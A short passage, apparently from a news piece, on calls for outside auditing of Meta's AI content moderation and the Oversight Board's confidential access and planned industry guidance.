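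Both groups want outsiders to be able to check Meta's AI moderation, though neither is asking Meta to go back to human review of everything. The Oversight Board may be in the best position to do this checking because Meta has given it early, confidential access to the new system. In October 2026 the Board asked the public how companies should audit such systems and decide which posts to send to human reviewers, and it plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. Because the Board's access is confidential, the public may still not learn how often Meta's AI misses a credible threat or wrongly bans someone.
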